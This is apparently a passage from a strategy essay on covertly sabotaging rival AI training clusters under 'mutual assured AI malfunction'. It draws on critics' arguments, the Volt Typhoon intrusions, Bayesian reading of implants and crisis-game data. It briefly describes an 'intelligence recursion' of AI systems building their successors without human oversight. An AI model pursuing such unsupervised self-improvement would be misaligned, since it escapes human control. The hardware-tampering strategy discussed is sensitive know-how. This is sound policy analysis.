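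The threat of tampering alone could slow a rival. A developer that fears altered hardware will spend more on inspections and may buy slower domestic chips. Hendrycks and Khoja count such costs as an advantage of MAIM because they leave the rival with less to spend on research. If precautions took up 10 percent of a developer's computing capacity, a six-month training run would take about 20 days longer. This effect does not depend on secrecy, so it is the best argument for including hardware tampering in a deterrence policy. However, the same precautions would make actual tampering harder.

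### Altering chips before anyone knows their use

Hendrycks and Khoja say sabotage would clearly be justified against an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. A developer could start one on servers that had been answering customers' questions a month earlier. By then, a saboteur could no longer intercept the servers on their way to the data center and would be years too late to change the design of their chips. The saboteur would therefore need to have already put implants in every large cluster that might host such a project.

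Most large clusters of AI chips would never host a dangerous AI project. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare to sabotage what is really a national cloud service. A saboteur that went after the biggest buyers of chips could also miss the most dangerous project. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.

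Early tampering also makes it harder to reward restraint. Deterrence is a bargain in which a rival holds back and nobody attacks its projects. A fault set to a timer would strike whether or not the rival had held back. A saboteur could choose not to trigger a fault that needed a remote command, but the command would not reach a disconnected cluster.

The number and variety of a rival's machines also limit the damage. MIRI notes that AI chips may be of different types and belong to different organizations, so defenders could detect an attack and stop it before it reached most of them. MIRI estimates that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. Losing 11 percent of a cluster would add about three weeks to a six-month training run.

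A project with several sites is even harder to slow. Suppose five equal sites share the work but run independently, and a saboteur slows one of them by a fifth. The project loses 4 percent of its computing capacity, which adds about a week to six months of work. If all five sites instead trained one model in sync, the slow site would hold back the others, but only until engineers disconnected it.

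As China replaces American accelerators, its projects may also become harder to sabotage through the supply chain, while American developers still depend on Taiwanese chip factories and on many data center parts from China. American projects might then be much more exposed to this kind of sabotage than Chinese ones.

### Critics and replies

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including clear red lines and near-certain success, and argue that MAIM lacks or may lack most of them. A developer can rebuild a destroyed data center or move its training elsewhere. The threat of retaliation might also deter the saboteur. They point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They also suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

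Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is being judged by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before it succeeds, so it does not need a guaranteed second strike. Their reply answers part of the comparison but does not show that covert sabotage would reliably disable a project.

MIRI's critique of the proposal distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make the rival worse off even if the project succeeds. To work as denial, sabotage would have to make failure nearly certain, but MIRI expects it only to delay the project. A government that believed its survival was at stake would continue despite the delay, so the other side would have to threaten wider attacks, with a much greater risk of war.

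As evidence, MIRI describes tabletop exercises in which players acting for the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small. The exercises are also weak evidence about real hardware, because the result depends on how much damage the organizers assume sabotage can do.

Three RAND researchers made a similar objection in 2025. They argued, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses about as much by giving up an AI project as by having it destroyed, so the threat of destruction gives it little reason to stop. Covert degradation is an even weaker threat. A developer that expected a 50% chance of a six-week delay would lose three weeks on average by continuing, and the whole project by giving in.

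RAND's critics also worried about mistakes. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, quotes their warning of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia and may start a war over ambiguous signs. He adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. This is a stronger objection to missile strikes than to hardware tampering. One altered chip design can reach hundreds of sites, though some may be in the saboteur's own country.

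Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that these risks come from the race, but a policy of sabotaging projects early also makes a government more likely to act on a false alarm.

They also argue that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. It can slow the rival, raise its costs and reveal its intentions, and it only has to work for some years, until states can build a more verifiable system. This claim is more modest than the original paper's suggestion that no power would dare attempt a monopoly. It is also easier to defend for covert degradation, which could plausibly delay a rival by weeks or months.

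Sabotage would have to succeed repeatedly to delay a rival by years. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, ask whether states would run out of ways to sabotage each other as defenses improved. If each operation set a rival back six weeks, a two-year delay would take 18 successful operations. If each had an 80 percent chance of going undetected, the chance that all 18 would go undetected is less than 2 percent.

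MIRI, one of the critics, has since proposed drawing red lines much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Chip production and data centers are easier to monitor than research inside a lab, and earlier red lines would give a saboteur more time to prepare. But enforcing them by tampering with chips would damage a great deal of harmless work.

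RAND's researchers have moved toward proposing ways to protect AI projects from attack. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that the United States disperse and harden its AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also want to make the American AI industry more resilient without disrupting its progress. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, advise states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

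Mazarr, writing in early 2026, thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment will justify a preventive attack. He saw little sign that officials in either country expected such a moment. If he is right, a six-week delay would rarely be decisive, but it might matter a great deal if a recursion could turn a short lead into a lasting one, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear.

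### The case for slowing a rival quietly

Covert degradation has clear advantages over open attack. A missile strike on a data center could kill its staff and start a war, whereas slowing a training run kills no one unless the same servers also run a hospital's software. Engineers can usually repair the damage by replacing parts and returning to a clean checkpoint, although a flaw in the chip's design would be much harder to remove. Leaders who do not know about the sabotage also face no public pressure to retaliate.

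Mistaken sabotage would also do less harm than a mistaken missile strike. If the officials in Arnold's scenario mistakenly slowed the Chinese cloud service's servers, its users would lose some computing time, whereas a missile might kill people. But because less harm is at stake, officials might approve covert sabotage on weaker evidence and make such mistakes more often.

A six-week delay could be valuable if negotiators were close to an agreement or researchers needed to finish testing a dangerous model. But it would not by itself lead a rival to negotiate, because a government that blames the delay on ordinary faults has no new reason to do so. If the rival's engineers found an implant during talks, the talks might collapse.

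*Against racing to AGI* gives another reason to keep the option of sabotage. If AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which it calls dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher write that avoiding this would require security strong enough to keep AI capabilities from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects. That balance would be very difficult to maintain in hardware, because a developer cannot control who finds a weakness it leaves in its servers.

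## How states read a discovered implant, from the Volt Typhoon case

A government that finds an intruder in its computers has to work out whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare an attack. The United States has faced this question since 2023 over Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that broke into American power, water, transport and communications networks. US agencies concluded that the group was prepositioning itself to disrupt those networks in a crisis. The group mostly used stolen passwords rather than altered hardware, but anyone who found an implant in an AI cluster would have to interpret similar evidence.

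### Little theft and a lot of patience

Microsoft disclosed the intrusions in May 2023, when the United States and four close allies issued a joint warning. Volt Typhoon had been active since mid-2021, according to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026). Microsoft had only medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to cut communications between the United States and Asia.

By February 2024 the US government had become more confident. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and the FBI judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment. The group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years.

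The agencies ruled out ordinary spying partly because some victims were small organizations that had few secrets worth stealing but provided essential services to larger organizations or important places. The hackers also did little once inside. They explored the network, copied passwords and left, then came back months or years later for newer ones. At one victim, they probably copied the password database from three central servers over four years. Security companies also saw them explore networks without taking data.

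The strongest evidence was the hackers' interest in the computers that run physical equipment. They tried manufacturers' default passwords on these machines, and in one confirmed case they got into a control system and could have reached a second. CISA and its partners warned that such access could let them disrupt energy and water controls or manipulate the cooling of server rooms. This could stop a training run without any tampering with the chips. The published accounts do not name any AI developer as a victim.

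Later evidence weakens the agencies' argument that the pattern did not fit espionage. Michael Horka, a researcher at the telecom company Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, has tracked the group for three years. He told Zetter (2026), in *Silent Train*, that the hackers had also stolen documents about military operations and the layout of networks. He thinks they are both spying and prepositioning. However, a saboteur also needs network plans, and a wish to steal military documents does not explain attempts to get into a water utility's controls. The judgment that China was preparing for disruption still looks right.

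### China's response and the hunt for the hackers

At a meeting in Geneva with the outgoing Biden administration in December 2024, Chinese officials reportedly linked the Volt Typhoon intrusions to American support for Taiwan. They had previously blamed a criminal group, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. The Wall Street Journal first reported the remarks in April 2025, citing unnamed people familiar with the meeting. Schneier (2025), in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, quotes the Journal's description of them as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning. China's foreign ministry called the Journal's story a distortion of facts, according to a Global Times headline that a reader posted under Schneier's article.

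If the Americans understood the remarks correctly, discovery had made the access more useful to China in one respect, because China could now use it as a threat without having to prove that it existed. A state that wanted to deter a rival's AI project might benefit in the same way if the rival found some of the state's implants but could not be sure it had found them all.

The American response has consisted mainly of public warnings, help for victims and court-approved operations against the hackers' tools. Volt Typhoon hid its origin by sending its traffic through a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that were mostly outdated routers. The FBI used the botnet's own control system to delete the malware from the routers, SecurityWeek reports. This botnet was the first of three Chinese botnets the United States has disrupted since December 2023, according to *China's Private-Sector Botnets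 Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026). The first two served different Chinese groups, and the third, disrupted in August 2026, belonged to a private company that worked for China's security ministry and military. The targets of that last campaign included the Department of Energy and power companies, according to court records cited in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026).

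Volt Typhoon adapted quickly after losing its botnet, relying more heavily on a method that Black Lotus Labs calls Silent Train and described publicly in October 2026. The hackers link several hijacked devices into a chain, use it to enter one target, and then abandon it. According to Horka, they can build a new chain in under two minutes, and their sessions last about four hours on average (Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*). He said this makes Silent Train hard to disrupt because "there isn't one network to take down". His team has notified hundreds of victims and does not believe it has found them all.

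American officials have become less confident that they can keep such hackers out. In June 2026 the acting head of CISA said major disruptions to critical infrastructure were inevitable (Geller, 2026). The government has shifted its emphasis from preventing attacks to recovering from them.

### American malware in Russia's power grid

The United States has reportedly prepared similar attacks. In June 2019 The New York Times, citing current and former officials, reported that American hackers had put potentially crippling malware inside Russia's power grid, partly to warn Moscow and partly to prepare for a conflict. President Trump said the story was untrue and called it "a virtual act of treason". But officials at his National Security Council had told the newspaper they had no security concerns about the details, which suggests some of them were content for Russia to read about the malware.

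There is no public evidence that China or the United States has used this access to cause a blackout. Each government presumably regards its own intrusions as a precaution and the other's as a threat.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan explained why this happens. He built on the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, its neighbor feels threatened and arms too, and both end up less safe.

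Buchanan argues that breaking into an important network takes time, so a state that might want to attack one in a war has to get in during peacetime. States also break into foreign networks for defense, for instance to learn how a rival's hackers work and whom they will target next. The early steps are much the same for an attacker, a spy and a defender. A government that finds an intruder therefore cannot easily tell which of these it is, and because a mistake could be disastrous, it tends to assume the worst. It may then break into more of the rival's networks, which frightens the rival in turn.

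The dilemma could be especially severe for AI. Suppose two states agree to limit their training runs, and one hacks into the other's largest cluster and leaves an implant to check compliance. If the other state finds the implant, it will see something that could also spoil its training.

In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham later apply the argument to a confrontation between the United States and China. They examine how one side might use force after discovering hackers who appear to be preparing a major cyberattack. They acknowledge that other scholars have found little evidence that cyber operations cause such escalation.

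### From 20 percent to 91 percent

Officials can weigh an implant's purpose with the same kind of odds that help investigators tell sabotage from a poor batch of chips. The formula, known as Bayes' rule, is:

new odds of sabotage = old odds × (chance of the finding if the purpose is sabotage / chance of the finding if it is spying)

Suppose officials initially think there is a 20 percent chance that any implant they find is for sabotage. They discover that someone has access to their servers. A spy needs access as much as a saboteur does, so the discovery is equally likely in either case and their estimate stays at 20 percent.

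Next, engineers find a function that can disable the servers. If such a function is ten times as likely in a sabotage implant as in a spying one, the odds of sabotage rise to 10 to 4, or about 71 percent. If a crisis had already raised the starting probability to 50 percent, the same discovery would bring it to about 91 percent.

Engineers might also search thoroughly and find no such function. The last row of the table assumes that they would find one in half of sabotage implants and in 5 percent of spying implants.

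| Finding | Belief in sabotage, starting from 20% | Belief in sabotage, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Access only | 20% | 50% |
| A disabling function | 71% | 91% |
| No disabling function | 12% | 34% |

Finding a disabling function therefore raises officials' alarm much more than a clean search lowers it. In a crisis, officials who searched and found nothing would still be more worried than they were in peacetime, before any search.

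The factor of ten is an assumption, and for many implants it would be too high. A spy may want to erase a server's firmware to destroy evidence, which also disables the server. An implant that can download new code may receive a disabling function later, so its current contents are weak evidence of its owner's plans.

Officials should also be careful not to give a crisis too much weight. If someone installed the implant three years earlier, this month's crisis is weak evidence of their motive then, although it makes them more likely to use the implant for sabotage now. Officials may also count the crisis twice, first by raising their initial estimate that the implant is meant for sabotage, and then by reading ambiguous code as more sinister than they would in calmer times. Even at 71 percent, there is more than a one-in-four chance that the implant is only for spying. All these figures assume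 that engineers have found a real implant, rather than an ordinary fault or an undocumented test function.

### Surveys about cyberattacks

Experiments suggest that people respond less aggressively to cyberattacks than to physical ones. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed Americans about hypothetical attacks on the United States. Schneider (2018) describes a version with nine scenarios involving a power plant, each combining a type of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with an effect (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout). The researchers then measured support for retaliatory air strikes. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of how an attack's secrecy affects public opinion, reports that Kreps and Schneider's published work found less support for retaliation against a cyberattack than against a physical attack with the same effects.

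In another survey, 52 percent of 800 people recruited online chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent preferred an escalatory cyber operation. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports that participants who played Chinese leaders in related games mostly preferred to wait and gather intelligence. However, Leal and Musgrave (2023) found in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* that the American public supports answering a cyberattack in kind.

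These surveys are only indirect evidence about implants. Most respondents consider a hypothetical attack that has already caused harm, whereas an implant may have done nothing yet. A few engineers and officials would be the first to hear of a real implant, and the public might never find out.

### A crisis game with 580 players

The best experimental evidence comes from *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), in which 580 players in 115 teams acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the second, it invaded the rest of the country and prepared its nuclear forces.

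The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. Teams in the first group had secret access that would probably stop the neighbor from launching its nuclear weapons. Teams in the second learned from intelligence reports that the neighbor had the same kind of access to their own weapons. Teams in the third were in both situations, and teams in the fourth were in neither.

| The team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second |
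|---|---|---|
| Had access to the neighbor's systems | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides had access | 38% | 11% |
| Neighbor had access to the team's systems | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side had access | 28% | 0% |

The teams with access behaved more dangerously than the teams that knew they were vulnerable. In the second scenario, 82 percent of the teams with one-sided access used it, as did 92 percent of those in a mutual standoff. Many combined its use with plans for air strikes or other attacks on the neighbor's nuclear forces. About 30 percent of the teams without access included using it in their plans anyway.

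Knowing about a vulnerability mostly made players cautious. Among those who were vulnerable and had no access of their own, 60 percent said this knowledge made them more restrained about nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 48 percent in the second. Some doubted that their weapons would work. But several teams took risky precautions, letting lower-ranking commanders order a launch or automating the decision.

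For AI, this suggests that the state that planted an implant may be more dangerous than the state that finds it. A government that believes it can switch off a rival's cluster may take risks elsewhere that it would otherwise avoid. The government that finds the implant may hold back, but it might also set up automatic retaliation in case its cluster fails. An ordinary fault could then set off an attack.

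The results warrant some caution. If the groups were about equal in size, 21 percent is only around six teams. No live opponent responded to the players' moves, so the game could not show a cycle of retaliation. Schneider and colleagues also told the vulnerable teams exactly what the neighbor's access could do and that it was unclear how to fix the weakness. By contrast, someone who finds an implant in an AI cluster may not know what it is for but can usually unplug the server.

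### Could AI hardware be an exception?

Many scholars have concluded that cyber operations rarely escalate into violence. Lonergan's *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* argues that secrecy and deniability give leaders time to calm down, and that leaders are reluctant to use valuable sources of intelligence for an attack. It allows for narrow exceptions, chiefly hacking that threatens the systems that control nuclear weapons.

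The record is less reassuring about crises. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that cyber operations have given governments a nonlethal way to respond to each other in the relatively calm decades since 1991, but could start a conflict in a tense period. A researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses notes that nobody has yet seen cyber operations in a military crisis between two equally powerful nuclear states. Volt Typhoon fits Healey and Jervis's argument. The United States responded with restraint, but it found the hackers in peacetime, before they had broken anything.

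AI clusters resemble the exceptions in some ways. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralized computing or command centers can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. A country's most advanced AI project may similarly depend on one or two sites. If leaders believed that a few months' lead in AI would decide the balance of power, they might see an implant at one of those sites as a threat to the country's survival.

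Hidden access can also cause a miscalculation that the target cannot correct, because it doesn't know the access exists. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that hacking into nuclear command systems can undermine deterrence and make war more likely. The attacker knows its enemy is weaker than it looks, but cannot say so without losing the access. The enemy doesn't know it has been weakened, so it refuses to back down. Two governments arguing over a dangerous AI project could misjudge each other in the same way if one had secretly compromised the other's cluster.

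But a developer can restart a spoiled training run from a clean checkpoint, while a country that cannot launch its weapons during an attack may get no second chance. Engineers also have days or weeks to examine a suspicious server, so AI hardware is probably not an exception in general. It could become one if a military ran its missile warning or nuclear planning on the same cluster, or if leaders on both sides were convinced that the next model would settle their rivalry.

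### Remove, watch, deceive, expose or retaliate

Suppose engineers find an implant in a server at a leading AI developer, and the government believes that a rival state put it there.

Removing the implant quietly protects that server and avoids a public confrontation, but it may leave other implants in place. If the engineers inspected 200 randomly chosen servers out of 10,000 and found one implant, the best estimate would be about 50 in the whole cluster. The rival may notice that one has stopped responding and use the rest before it loses them. Removing the implant hastily can also destroy the evidence of who installed it and why.

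Watching the implant could reveal its purpose, particularly if its owner sends it new instructions, but the owner might trigger it in the meantime. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the implant is for sabotage, and a 5 percent chance each month that a saboteur would trigger it. The chance of sabotage over three months of watching is then about 3 percent. If a crisis raised those two chances to 91 percent and 30 percent, the three-month figure would be about 60 percent. Engineers can reduce the damage by moving important work to other machines first, although the intruder might notice. Watching hackers as careful as Volt Typhoon's would also take patience, since they may connect for a few hours and then stay away for months.

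A government could also feed the implant false data, for instance by making a large training run look like routine work for customers. This might persuade a worried rival that it has no reason to attack. But if the rival discovered the trick, it would conclude that the project was more dangerous than it had thought and would distrust honest reassurances later. Exaggerating the project's progress to intimidate the rival would be worse, because it could provoke the sabotage the government wanted to prevent.

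Publicly disclosing an implant helps other owners of the same hardware search for implants, as the 2024 advisory helped utilities look for signs of Volt Typhoon, but it also shows the intruder what the defenders know. Leaders may face pressure to retaliate, and the server's manufacturer could lose customers even if it did nothing wrong. A private warning to other developers would provide much of the benefit, but news shared with dozens of companies might leak.

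Retaliation is the riskiest response, because the government has to be right about both the purpose and the culprit. If it is 71 percent sure that the implant is for sabotage and 80 percent sure which state installed it, and the two judgments are independent, there is only a 57 percent chance that it would punish a state that had planned sabotage. If it retaliated with its own hidden implants, the government would also lose intelligence just when it most needed to know what the rival was doing.

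In peacetime, it is usually most sensible to move important work off the affected server, keep the server as evidence, and watch it in isolation while engineers search the rest of the cluster. In a crisis, there is a much stronger case for quickly removing every implant. The government can take either course before deciding whether the rival was spying or preparing an attack.

### Talking to the intruder

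A private message can make a quick and mistaken response less likely. The finder could tell the rival that it has discovered the implant and is removing it, and that it would treat any sudden failure in the cluster as an attack. This gives the rival a reason not to trigger the remaining implants, but it also warns the rival to hide them better.

The rival will probably say it was only spying, or deny everything. Neither answer should change the finder's estimate of the implant's purpose much, because a saboteur would say the same. To be more convincing, the rival would have to give something up. It could, for example, reveal where its other implants are, and so lose both the intelligence they provide and the chance to use them for sabotage. Few governments would do this in an ordinary dispute, but one that feared an imminent war might.

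Governments can prepare now to discuss a discovered implant. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the communication link between their nuclear risk centers for urgent questions about cyber incidents. Rivals in AI could name officials and engineers to handle questions about discovered implants, and agree to keep military warning systems off the clusters that train commercial models. They could also replace some spying with declared inspections, so that checking compliance would no longer be an innocent explanation for a hidden implant.

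The wording matters because American officials had months to consider what their Chinese counterparts meant at the Geneva meeting and still did not all agree. If an AI cluster had just failed during a confrontation over Taiwan, they might have had only hours to interpret a similar remark.
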